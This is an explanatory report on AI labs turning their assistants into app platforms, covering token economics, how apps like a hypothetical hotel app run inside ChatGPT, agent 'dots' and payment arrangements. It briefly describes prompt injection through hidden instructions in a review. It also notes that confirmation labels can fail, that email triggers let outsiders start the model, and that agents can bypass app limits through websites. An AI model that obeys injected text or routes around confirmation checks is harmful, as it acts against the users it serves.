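# How frontier AI developers run platforms for outside developers, and what that does to safety

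## From selling model access to running a platform

A frontier AI laboratory, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A lab can earn money from a model by building its own product, usually a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and charging people to use it. It can also sell other companies access to the model so they can build products with it. These businesses were separate for some years, but since 2023 the labs, especially OpenAI, have been combining them. They let other companies' software run inside their assistants, list it where users can find it, and sell it to their business customers. OpenAI also lets people log in to outside products with their ChatGPT account. A company that does these things runs a platform, much as Apple does with the iPhone and its App Store.

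### The terms

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A hotel's website, for example, can send guests' reviews to a lab's model through the lab's API and get translations back. The lab charges the hotel by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word, and quotes prices per million tokens.

An API product is one that an outside developer builds on a lab's API and runs itself. For example, the AI features in Notion, a program for notes and shared documents, depend on the labs' models, but customers sign up with Notion, pay it directly and may never learn whose model they are using.

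Assistant apps reverse this arrangement, with the developer's software running inside the lab's assistant. *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "Spotify, make a playlist for my party this Friday", which can bring the Spotify app into the conversation. ChatGPT can also suggest an app without being asked. If a user mentions buying a house, for example, it may suggest the Zillow app for browsing property listings. OpenAI has called such software plugins, GPTs and apps, and in 2026 it went back to "plugins". This report uses "assistant app" for all of them.

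Users find assistant apps in an app directory, a list inside the assistant. A student making a poster can look there for a design tool such as Canva. An enterprise marketplace is a catalogue for a lab's business customers. Large customers often contract to spend a set amount with a lab over a period. According to *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), OpenAI's Marketplace lets eligible customers use part of that commitment to buy approved software from partners, so a design department could use it to pay for Figma.

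The owner of a directory or marketplace runs a two-sided market, which serves two groups that each gain when the other grows. With payment cards, for example, shoppers want a card that shops accept, and shops accept the cards that shoppers carry. Such a market is hard to start because neither group has much reason to join before the other. A lab with a popular assistant already has the users, so it only needs to attract developers.

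### The steps from 2020 to 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens its API, at first to invited developers |
| March 2023 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT plugins, its first outside software inside the assistant |
| May 2023 | Microsoft adopts OpenAI's plugin format for its own Copilot assistants |
| November 2023 | OpenAI introduces GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files |
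| January 2024 | OpenAI opens the GPT Store, a directory of GPTs |
| April 2025 | Google's cloud business announces a marketplace for AI agents that its partners build |
| October 2025 | OpenAI releases a preview of the Apps SDK, a kit for building assistant apps |
| December 2025 | OpenAI opens app submissions to outside developers |
| March 2026 | Anthropic opens the Claude Marketplace for its business customers |
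| 29 September 2026 | At its DevDay conference OpenAI adds fuller app interfaces, an enterprise marketplace and a ChatGPT login for outside products |

OpenAI needed several tries to build an app platform. *OpenAI wants to be the App Store of AI* (Heath, 2023) compared the company to Apple when it announced GPTs. Two years later, the programmer Simon Willison live-blogged the launch of the Apps SDK from the audience and noted that the speakers mentioned GPTs as an earlier effort but not plugins, the original experiment (*OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). OpenAI had shut plugins down in 2024. The Apps SDK began with seven pilot partners. By September 2026, OpenAI counted more than 4,000 apps, over 30 launch partners in its marketplace and 16 companies that accepted the ChatGPT login, according to *OpenAI convierte a ChatGPT en una plataforma para descubrir y usar aplicaciones* (Infobae,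 2026).

The audience grew in the meantime. Willison recorded the figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave on stage: 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports 900 million for June 2026. For late September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include users of the company's other products, although Infobae gives the number for ChatGPT alone. These are all the company's own counts, but even if they are much too high, a developer whose app appears in ChatGPT has a potential audience that few other channels can match.

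### Why a seller of tokens wants more to sell

Tokens keep getting cheaper. Stanford's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, reports that a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a fixed level of ability becomes about 13 times cheaper each year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that this estimate relies on a single multiple-choice test and on price data that begin in 2023.

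Those figures hold quality constant, but many customers move to newer, more expensive models as these come out, so the average price that businesses pay is a better guide to what a lab earns per token. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, can see its clients' AI bills. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* reports that the average fell from $10 per million tokens to $2.50 in the year to March 2025. Ramp's later index tracks what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported for Axios that the index in October 2026 was 48% below a late-February peak of $1.22, which puts it at about 63 cents. Asianet Newsable, which also cites Axios and Ramp, gives 59 cents for 20 October.

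Price cuts account for part of it. In September OpenAI halved the API prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic made large cuts to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays TechCrunch. Caching accounts for another part. Agents, programs that work through a long task in many steps, resend much of the same text to the model at each step, and labs charge far less for text they have stored from an earlier step.

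Customers have also been choosing cheaper models, which lowers the average even when list prices stay the same. Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026) makes this point about a rival index from Silicon Data, and it applies to Ramp's average too. Ramp's numbers fit poorly with some analysts' view that the main cause is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and many of which are Chinese. Ramp's index excludes these models, and *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. If open models are lowering Ramp's average, it must be mostly by pushing OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices.

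Lower prices need not reduce the labs' income if customers use enough more, and customers do use far more. Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It’s more expensive than ever* estimated in 2025 that a simple chat answer takes 50 to 500 tokens and an agent's multi-step job 100,000 to a million or more. For most of the period the extra usage more than made up for the price cuts, but in August and September 2026 Ramp saw usage climb while spending stayed almost flat. Spending then rose by 8.9% in the month to 23 October, but at the end of November *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) still described spending growth as sharply slower. Phillips added that, awkwardly for the labs, the cost of renting the chips that run the models had risen over the year while token prices fell.

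Labs cut prices because customers can get something similar from a competitor. Roytburg likens tokens to salt and wheat, though the comparison is imperfect, since in September businesses were paying Anthropic about 90 cents per million tokens, nearly twice the 48 cents they were paying OpenAI. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told her that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that this advantage was shrinking.

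Switching to another lab is also easy. An API product sends and receives text, so its developer can often redirect the requests to another lab's model with modest changes to the code. Services such as OpenRouter offer many labs' models through one interface. Kharazian told Phillips that when a new model comes out, billions of dollars of business spending can shift from one provider to another within a month. Contracts don't do much to keep customers either. The blog Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) quotes him as saying that customers who do commit to unusually high spending get discounts in return, so a contract may lower the price without adding volume. The same blog, citing Reuters, reports that two unnamed customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If that is right, losing either one could noticeably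 reduce the company's revenue.

A platform makes it harder for customers to leave. Someone who keeps documents in an assistant and has connected it to a calendar, a mailbox and a dozen apps has to set all of that up again to switch. A company that pays for its design software out of its OpenAI commitment has one more reason to renew. Realtid's *AI-tokens har aldrig varit billigare* infers more generally that advantage may shift from the model itself to distribution, data, memory and knowledge of the user. Developers are less tied to the platform. OpenAI built the Apps SDK on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, and released the kit as open source. An app can therefore run in any assistant that adopts the standard, although its developer can't take the audience along.

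That audience also gives developers a way around Apple and Google, whose stores distribute most phone software. Infobae describes how a developer could sell a subscription on its own website and then connect the service to ChatGPT, where the customer's agent would use it. OpenAI would then decide which software people come across. Developers would still depend partly on Apple and Google, because OpenAI distributes its own phone app through their stores. OpenAI did not announce a billing or revenue-sharing system at DevDay, so it is unclear what developers will eventually pay to reach customers this way.

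### The case for staying a supplier

Unlike a lab that only sells model access, a platform owner very often competes with its customers. Notion was among the first partners for the ChatGPT login at DevDay 2026. At the same event, OpenAI introduced documents, spreadsheets and slides inside ChatGPT, which Shipper says are meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Developers who see this have good reason to keep a second lab's model ready. Running a platform ties users more closely to a lab, but it may also make the companies that buy the most tokens less committed to that lab.

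The business of supplying models has also grown fast. By Altman's figures, traffic through OpenAI's API rose thirtyfold, from 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 to 6 billion in October 2025, while weekly ChatGPT users grew eightfold. A supplier can leave the user interface, customer service and much of the product design to others. A platform owner takes on much of that work and also has to check other people's software, so it can end up attempting more than it can do well. Shipper likes the ambition but found OpenAI's new always-on agents too buggy to recommend. He worries that by launching so much at once, the company will lose the simplicity that made its coding tool good.

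Labs have other ways out of a price war. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens, which a lab could arrange without opening a directory. Prices might also recover. In Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (March 2026), May Habib, the chief executive of the AI company Writer, predicted that the labs would go public and raise prices "because they have to". Ramp's average fell by nearly half between late February and October, but Habib tied her forecast to the stock-market listings, so a fall while the labs are still preparing to list is weak evidence against it.

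The case for remaining a supplier looks strongest for a lab that can charge more than its rivals and whose largest customers are software companies. That describes Anthropic better than OpenAI, judging by Ramp's price data and Freedom Bunker's guess that Anthropic's two big customers make coding tools. Anthropic opened a marketplace anyway. OpenAI has lower prices and a larger consumer audience, so it has more to gain from a platform and less to lose.

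### The safety question

Each of these steps lets more people outside the lab shape what the model does. When a lab runs only its own assistant, its employees write the standing instructions and choose the tools. With an API, thousands of outside developers write their own instructions and decide who can use the result. With assistant apps, outside developers supply text that the model reads and actions that it can take, and one conversation may involve apps from several developers. OpenAI's new agents, called dots, go further. Each has a computer and a browser in the cloud, can draw on the catalogue of more than 4,000 apps, and puts together the tools for a job itself. A lab can train and dismiss its employees, but its control over outside developers comes from a contract, a usage policy, some review of what they submit and the power to cut them off. The platform's safety depends on how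 well these controls work.

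## How an outside app runs inside an assistant

The path of one request through ChatGPT shows where those controls act. A hypothetical hotel chain, Harbour Hotels, has an app in ChatGPT's directory. A user who has installed the app types, "Find me a quiet room in Lisbon for two nights from 12 March, under €150." OpenAI runs the assistant and the model, Harbour runs the app, and each company sees a different part of what happens next.

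### What the hotel writes in advance

Harbour's half of the app is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program on computers that Harbour controls. It exchanges messages with ChatGPT in the format set by MCP, the open standard behind the Apps SDK. OpenAI's *What is MCP?* explains that such a server lists its tools, runs a tool when the model calls it, and can send back an interface for the user. A tool is a single operation, so Harbour might offer one that searches for rooms, one that holds a room and one that cancels a booking.

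For each tool, Harbour writes a name, a description of when to use it, and a form for the model to fill in, with fields such as city, dates and maximum price. It also attaches three yes-or-no labels for whether the tool only reads data, whether it can do something that is hard to undo, and whether it reaches the public internet or other open-ended outside parties. The search tool is read-only, for example, and the cancellation tool is destructive. According to OpenAI's *Build an MCP server*, the labels help ChatGPT decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Harbour sets the labels itself, so a wrong one could lead ChatGPT to skip a confirmation it should have asked for, unless OpenAI's review catches the mistake.

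The server can also send general instructions, such as telling the model to check a room's availability before holding it. ChatGPT began reading these instructions in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*.

The model reads all of this text but can't inspect the code behind it, so it relies on Harbour's description of what a tool does. Harbour can change that code without changing the description, and OpenAI lists the freedom to "update server behavior independently" among the advantages of running a server. This makes bug fixes easy, but it also means that a tool may behave differently in June than it did when OpenAI reviewed it in March.

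### From the request to the room

**Choosing a tool.** ChatGPT uses installed apps automatically when they seem relevant, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, and the user can choose a specific one by typing @ and its name. Here the model picks Harbour's search tool and fills in Lisbon, the dates and the price limit. It can't pass on "quiet" if Harbour's form has no field for it. OpenAI has the whole conversation at this point, but Harbour receives nothing until the model calls its server. Harbour therefore never learns about requests for which the model chose a competitor.

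**Logging in.** Harbour can let anyone search for rooms. OpenAI's *Authentication* advises developers to make users log in for anything that exposes a customer's data or changes something. Harbour's server sends ChatGPT the address of its login page and a list of possible permissions, such as reading or making bookings. ChatGPT then sends the user to that page. The login uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing their password. The user sees the permissions and accepts or refuses. After that, Harbour has to check every request itself. OpenAI tells developers to "never rely on the model to decide whether a user has access".

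The login determines what ChatGPT can do in the user's Harbour account, and a separate setting in ChatGPT determines when it has to ask first. OpenAI introduced this setting in June 2026. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Some individual apps offer the last level, but it isn't available as a default for a whole account. When ChatGPT asks, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action. OpenAI decides which actions count as risky, and its examples include sending messages, deleting records, buying things and sharing health information. Tightening the setting doesn't take back any access from the app, so a user who wants to do that has to disconnect the account.

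Financial trades have stricter rules. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* requires a new confirmation for each trade, through a process the financial company controls. But OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* still list carrying out investment trades among the services apps may not offer, so either OpenAI makes exceptions for chosen partners or the guidelines are out of date.

**Sending the data.** Harbour receives the completed form. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists other data it may receive: relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories from earlier conversations if the user has Memory turned on, the user's IP address, device and language, and an approximate location. An app gets the device's precise location only if the user turns that on. Since January 2026, each call has also carried an anonymised conversation number, which lets Harbour tell that a search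 and a later hold came from the same conversation.

OpenAI forbids apps to ask for the full conversation or for fields they might want "just in case". But the model fills in the form, and it may include details the app didn't ask for. If the user mentioned a hip operation last week, the model might include a request for a room near the lift. That would improve the booking, but it would also reveal something about the user's health to the hotel chain. Once the data is on Harbour's server, Harbour's privacy policy governs it. Users can read that policy before they install the app, and some large employers can look up records of what their staff's apps sent and received.

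**Getting the result.** Harbour's server returns a list of rooms. The model receives their names, prices and reference numbers, and uses the reference numbers in later calls. The server can also attach data that the model doesn't receive, for use in an interactive panel, which is a small Harbour web page inside the conversation. OpenAI's *Plugins* describes how the panel exchanges messages with ChatGPT. The panel might show the rooms as a row of cards or on a full-screen map. If the user clicks a room, the panel can call a tool directly or post a message into the conversation. Because the user may be looking at photos and maps that the model hasn't received, the model's advice on the rooms could be less useful than it sounds.

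**Deciding what comes next.** The model can now answer, search again, or use another app, such as the user's calendar. Harbour influences that choice because the model reads whatever Harbour's server returns. Anyone whose text Harbour passes on also influences it, such as a guest who has hidden instructions in a review (an attack called prompt injection). Suppose the model proposes to hold the €140 room. ChatGPT shows its card, the user approves, and Harbour's server makes the reservation.

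OpenAI's guidelines limit commerce in apps to physical goods, and with a few exceptions, buyers must pay on the developer's own website. A hotel room is neither a physical good nor one of the digital products that OpenAI bans by name. In this example, the user finishes booking on Harbour's site, where Harbour can see everything and OpenAI can see much less.

ChatGPT can save details from an app to its memory unless the app or source blocks that. OpenAI may also train its models on such information from personal accounts if the training setting is left on. By default, it doesn't train on information from business accounts. Disconnecting Harbour stops future access but doesn't delete old conversations or memories.

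### How much earlier apps collected

The best measurements of what outside developers ask for come from the GPT system that preceded today's apps. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 119,500 GPTs gathered in May 2024, nearly all through outside websites that listed them. It focuses on Actions, the part of a GPT that could send data to an outside server. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had any, but the sample contained 4,592 different Actions, most of them from companies other than the GPT's maker.

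The researchers studied developers' descriptions of each piece of data an Action requested, rather than running the Actions at scale. Three people labelled a thousand of these descriptions by hand, and a language model used those labels as examples to sort the rest into 145 types of data. When people checked about 2,000 of the model's labels, about 92% were right.

About half of the Actions collected five or more types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Roughly 500 GPTs in the sample, or 9.1% of those with Actions, had an Action that collected security credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Most of these asked for API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves. Only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions asked for passwords. When the researchers tried one task-management GPT, it collected users' names and passwords in plain text.

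A recipe GPT called Healthy Chef shows how the extra collection happened. One of its two Actions found recipes and received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other belonged to an advertising company and received the user's entire request, including health details it didn't need. Users had little reason to suspect that an advertiser was receiving their requests.

Wu and colleagues also used a language model to compare the Actions with their privacy policies. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. All of these figures are based on what developers said they wanted, so they don't show how much data users sent or what happened to it afterwards. The researchers also gave obscure and popular GPTs equal weight.

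OpenAI has since replaced most of that system. By August 2026 it no longer let people create GPTs on personal accounts, according to its help pages, as quoted in the forum post *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). For affected business customers, OpenAI ended GPT creation on 26 October and set 11 December as the standard date for retiring existing GPTs. According to the software vendor Pickaxe, a GPT's instructions can move into the new format, but its Actions have to be rebuilt.

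The rules are also tougher. Apps must not carry advertising, which would rule out Healthy Chef's second Action. Developers have to verify their identity and publish a privacy policy that covers what they collect, why, and who receives it. OpenAI reviews apps before it lists them, whereas in 2024 it told users that it might not. The 2024 figures may therefore no longer hold. But OpenAI already banned the collection of passwords in 2024, and some GPTs collected them anyway, so the new rules will work better only if OpenAI enforces them better.

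### Which app gets the request

If the user has installed two hotel apps, the model chooses between them based largely on the developers' own descriptions. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* explains how to write these well. Harbour should collect three kinds of sample requests: some that name Harbour, some that only describe what the user wants, and some that should not trigger Harbour's app. It should then test how often the model calls the right tool, changing one piece of wording at a time and retesting. OpenAI compares this process to writing product copy.

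Search engines created a similar incentive for website owners, who learned to write for search rankings as much as for readers. OpenAI tries to prevent the worst abuses by banning descriptions that call an app the best, disparage competitors or tell the model to prefer one app over another. A developer can still gain an edge within these rules by testing its descriptions more patiently than its rivals do, which favours companies that can pay someone to do it.

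ChatGPT also suggests apps that the user hasn't installed, but OpenAI discloses less about these suggestions. Apps with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may qualify for suggestions in conversation and better placement in the directory. OpenAI's *Build with the Apps SDK* also mentions design and functionality. The directory has sections for popular and new apps. OpenAI gives some apps a badge to indicate that it has checked their quality, reliability and usefulness. It awards the badge through a programme for developers it selects.

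OpenAI doesn't explain in these documents how it measures satisfaction, how much each factor counts, or whether a business deal with OpenAI can help an app. In *Can app metadata and tool descriptions improve how ChatGPT discovers tools*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the maker of a travel app asks how to get the model to select its lounge finder when someone types "Can I wait comfortably at Madrid airport?" OpenAI has decent reasons for some secrecy, since a published ranking formula is easier to game. But without one, Harbour can't tell whether it is losing customers because of its wording, its product or a decision at OpenAI.

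### Why companies held back

Apps in ChatGPT got off to a slow start. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) drew on interviews with app makers in March, six months after the launch. ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations by then, but they were hard to find, and partner companies had limited what their apps could do.

The hotel example suggests why a partner might offer only a limited app, which lets it be present in ChatGPT without giving up much. On its own website, Harbour can show a guest a nicer room, offer breakfast and sign them up for its loyalty scheme. In ChatGPT, it gets a form with a city and a price limit, and the model may list its rooms beside a competitor's. If guests get used to booking that way, they become OpenAI's customers at least as much as Harbour's.

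OpenAI's current guidelines restrict this. A developer that offers a feature both on its own website and in ChatGPT may not make the ChatGPT version worse or charge ChatGPT users extra. Harbour could still leave a feature out of the app.

OpenAI counted more than 4,000 apps by September, which suggests that developers overcame much of their reluctance to build them. The count doesn't measure how often people use the apps or how much each one can do. It may also include more kinds of products than before, because what OpenAI now calls a plugin can be just written instructions for the model.

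### What OpenAI added in September 2026

The plugin extensions that OpenAI announced at DevDay gave outside companies more room on the screen. An app can have its own icon in ChatGPT's sidebar that opens the full app. It can also add panels to a conversation, open and edit supported files, and let users mention a particular item in a request. Harbour could build a page listing all of a guest's bookings, and the guest could point to one and ask ChatGPT to move it by a day. The extensions address part of the app makers' complaint, because people can return to an app without waiting for the model to suggest it.

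The event trigger is the more important change for oversight. It starts the model working when something happens in an outside service, rather than when the user sends a message, as in the Lisbon example. A user might tell ChatGPT to draft a reply whenever a certain client emails. OpenAI's examples of supported events are new Gmail messages, new messages in a Slack channel and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The user sets the conditions beforehand, and the task can reach only what the connected account allows. If an action needs approval, the task stops and waits for it.

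This is convenient, but it lets strangers start the model by sending an email, possibly when the user isn't watching.

### Agents that don't wait for a prompt

Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, need even less prompting. Mediasat reports that a dot watches connected mailboxes and calendars for changes the user may have missed and points them out unasked. It can also keep working while the user is offline. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

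A dot could do the same with the Lisbon room. It might find Harbour's confirmation in the user's email, search each night for the same dates and propose a change when the price falls. Each search would send data to Harbour. The user would have logged in to Harbour once, weeks earlier, and might have forgotten.

That makes the permission settings very important. Someone who chooses "always ask" has to approve every look at their email, which defeats much of the purpose of a dot, so users have a good reason to pick a looser setting. OpenAI also said in December that dots had become less likely to ask again for permission they already had, while still checking before important actions. It gave no figures for how often dots ask unnecessarily or fail to ask when they should.

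OpenAI added a view that shows what a dot is working on, what it is watching and what it has finished, and users can stop a task there. Users have less control over what a dot remembers. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that they can't delete individual memories and have to delete the whole dot to clear its memory.

A dot can also bypass the app. With the user's approval, it can use its browser to log in to websites with saved passwords. If Harbour leaves cancellations out of its app, a dot may still be able to cancel through Harbour's website, as a person would. Harbour then loses the control it gets from choosing which tools to offer. OpenAI also loses the labels that mark an action as destructive, because ordinary websites don't have them, and the model has to infer from the page whether an action is destructive.

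OpenAI first offered dots on the expensive Pro plan and some business plans. On 19 November it started a small test on Plus, which costs $20 a month, and opened dots to everyone on Business Standard, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). On 2 December it extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and, across eligible plans, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It also turned them on by default for Enterprise customers. Free ChatGPT users still had no access, and OpenAI gave no date for when they would.

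The number of apps a dot can use is less certain. Engadget reported over 4,000 in November, and iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reported more than 10,000 plugins in December. The catalogue is unlikely to have more than doubled in two weeks, so the first figure may have been out of date, or the two may count different things.

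## How the money is divided

A hypothetical company sells a study app for $15 a month. The app uses a lab's model to write quizzes, and an average customer's quizzes cost $6 a month at the lab's API prices. If the company sells the app on its own website, the lab receives $6 and the company keeps $9, from which it pays its staff, taxes and card-processing fees.

A platform can change this split by taking a share of the $15 or by covering the $6. It can also pay the developer directly, or let customers pay from money they have already promised to the lab. Labs have tried or promised each of these since 2024. Cloud companies take their own share when they resell the labs' models.

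| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by usage | OpenAI | Makers of popular GPTs | Small US pilot, and OpenAI is now phasing GPTs out |
| Commission on purchases | The merchant, out of the sale | OpenAI | OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout, and ChatGPT Wallet has no fee at launch |
| Committed spending | A business customer, from money it has contracted to spend with the lab | The lab's software partners | Open at Anthropic and OpenAI |
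| Portable allowance | The user, through a ChatGPT subscription | The developer, which saves on model calls | Open with the first partners |
| Cloud resale | The cloud company's customer | The cloud company keeps a fee and the lab gets the rest | Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue |

None of these works like Apple's App Store, where Apple bills the customer, keeps a percentage and pays the developer the rest. OpenAI announced no such billing or revenue-sharing system at DevDay 2026 and appears not to have announced one since. ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, pays merchants through their own checkouts.

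### What Apple's rate would do to an AI product

Apple's standard commission on digital goods and subscriptions is 30%. For subscriptions, it drops to 15% after a subscriber's first year, and small developers in a special programme pay 15% from the start. Some countries have different rules. The labs pay the commission too. At the standard rates, OpenAI pays Apple $6 a month for a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription bought in the iPhone app, falling to $3 a month after the first year.

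If a lab charged the study app 30%, its commission would be $4.50. The developer would still owe $6 for model calls, so it would keep $4.50 and the lab would collect $10.50. At 15%, the developer would keep $6.75 and the lab would collect $8.25.

If the price is P, the model calls cost C and the commission rate is r, the developer keeps (1 − r)P − C and the lab collects rP + C. A 30% commission halves what the study app's maker keeps, from $9 to $4.50, because it applies to the whole price, including the part that pays for the model. The maker of a simple puzzle game that costs almost nothing per player would lose only 30% of its $15.

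Heavy users make this worse. If a student runs up $12 of model calls, the developer keeps $3 without a commission but loses $1.50 with a 30% commission. A lab could soften the effect by charging commission only on the revenue left after paying for model calls. It would then take $2.70 from the average customer and leave the developer $6.30.

### The GPT Store's promise to pay by usage

OpenAI's first plan was to pay developers itself. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, published in January 2024, it promised a revenue programme in the first quarter of that year. The programme would begin with makers in the United States, who would be paid based on how much people used their GPTs. OpenAI gave no rate and said it would explain the criteria later.

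This was generous on paper, because a GPT ran inside ChatGPT, so its maker didn't pay for model calls and could have earned money without charging anyone. But many makers would have shared the money. Users had created more than 3 million GPTs in two months, although many never appeared in the store. If OpenAI had divided $1 million a month equally among 3 million GPTs, each would have earned 33 cents a month. Payment by usage would have given most of the money to a few popular GPTs and almost nothing to the rest.

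OpenAI then tested payments with a small group of invited US makers. It doesn't appear to have published what they earned or when the test ended. In *Guidance for GPT Store builders outside the US*, a post on the company's forum, Johannes asked whether makers in France and Germany could expect the programme, because the answer would help him choose between building GPTs and API products. A reply said that OpenAI was not extending any revenue sharing to more users, and complained that the company had got its content without delivering the income. There is no evidence that the person who replied spoke for OpenAI, but the company is now phasing out GPTs, so a general programme for their makers looks very unlikely.

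### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI next tried to earn money from shopping. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that lets an assistant place an order with a shop's own systems. OpenAI used the protocol for Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase, and shoppers paid nothing extra.

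Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI quickly moved away from Instant Checkout and by March had turned to helping people find and compare products. OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. For now, only adults in the United States with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and a US-issued card can use it, and they do so through dots.

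A user adds a card once and asks the dot to find a pair of running shoes. The dot fills the basket on the shop's website. The user then sees the shop, the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The dot pays with the token at the shop's usual checkout, and neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card number.

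The shop sets the price and handles delivery, returns and customer service, as in any online sale. OpenAI takes no cut of the sale. UA.News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for purchases via AI agents*, which relays CNBC, reports that the company doesn't plan to charge transaction fees "initially", so it could add one later. If a dot bought the study app on the developer's website this way, the developer would keep the same $9 as before.

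OpenAI has reasons to wait before charging merchants. Many shops' fraud systems treat purchases by software agents as suspicious, and some companies don't want them. UA.News reports that Amazon doesn't let agents buy on its site and that United Airlines said it would block them from its booking systems. A fee would give other merchants a reason to do the same. Meanwhile, OpenAI is asking merchants to claim their listings in ChatGPT and upload current prices and stock. If many do, OpenAI will have a large product catalogue and a working payment system before it has to decide what to charge.

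OpenAI also hopes to reduce the attention users must give each purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase, and The Paypers presents advance approval as something OpenAI expects to add. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*, however, describes spending limits and recurring purchases as though users could already authorise them in advance.

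### Spending a commitment on other companies' software

In the marketplaces for business customers, buyers spend money they have already promised to a lab. For example, a bank might have contracted to spend $1 million with Anthropic this year but expect to use only $850,000 of it on Claude. Through the Claude Marketplace, it can spend part of its commitment on software from Anthropic's partners. Anthropic reportedly takes no commission on these sales.

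This makes a large commitment less risky for the bank, since money it can't use on Claude can still buy something useful. The partner gets a sale without persuading the bank to find a new budget. Cloud companies have let customers spend part of their commitments on outside software in the same way for years.

The lab gives up some income in return. If the bank spends $150,000 on partners' software and Anthropic passes all of it on, Anthropic is left with $850,000. If the partners' products run on Claude and spend 40% of their revenue on model calls, as the study app does, Anthropic recovers $60,000 and ends up with $910,000. That is $90,000 less than if it had kept the bank's unused money. But a customer who wastes $150,000 one year will probably commit to less the next, so it is fairer to compare the marketplace with a smaller renewal.

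OpenAI's Marketplace works in much the same way, but it is less clear whether OpenAI keeps a percentage. Its contracts with individual partners could include a fee even without a general revenue-sharing system.

Neither marketplace helps the study app much unless its maker can sell to large organisations, because a student paying $15 a month has no committed spending to redirect.

### Letting users bring their own allowance

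"Sign in with ChatGPT" can help a developer of consumer products more directly. A ChatGPT subscription includes some model use, and a portable allowance lets the subscriber use part of it inside another company's product, so the product's developer doesn't have to pay for those calls. The 16 launch partners may not all use the allowance, since a login by itself only identifies the user.

If the allowance covers all of the study app's model calls, the developer keeps the full $15. The user has already paid OpenAI through the subscription, and OpenAI receives nothing more. The developer could instead lower its price to $9 and earn as much per customer as before, which would give the user the whole saving.

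| Arrangement for the study app | Customer pays | Developer keeps | Lab receives from the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commission, developer pays for model calls | $15 | $9.00 | $6.00 |
| 15% commission to the lab | $15 | $6.75 | $8.25 |
| 30% commission to the lab | $15 | $4.50 | $10.50 |
| Allowance covers all model calls | $15 | $15.00 | $0 |
| Allowance covers $4 of the $6 | $15 | $13.00 | $2.00 |
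| Allowance covers all model calls, and the developer cuts its price | $9 | $9.00 | $0 |
| Allowance covers all model calls, with a 30% commission | $15 | $10.50 | $4.50 |

The last row describes an arrangement that OpenAI hasn't announced, but it would suit both sides. The developer would pay $4.50 in commission and save $6 on model calls, so it would earn $1.50 more than it does on its own website today. A lab could therefore make Apple's rate much easier to accept by offering the allowance first. The developer would then depend on the lab to keep both terms unchanged.

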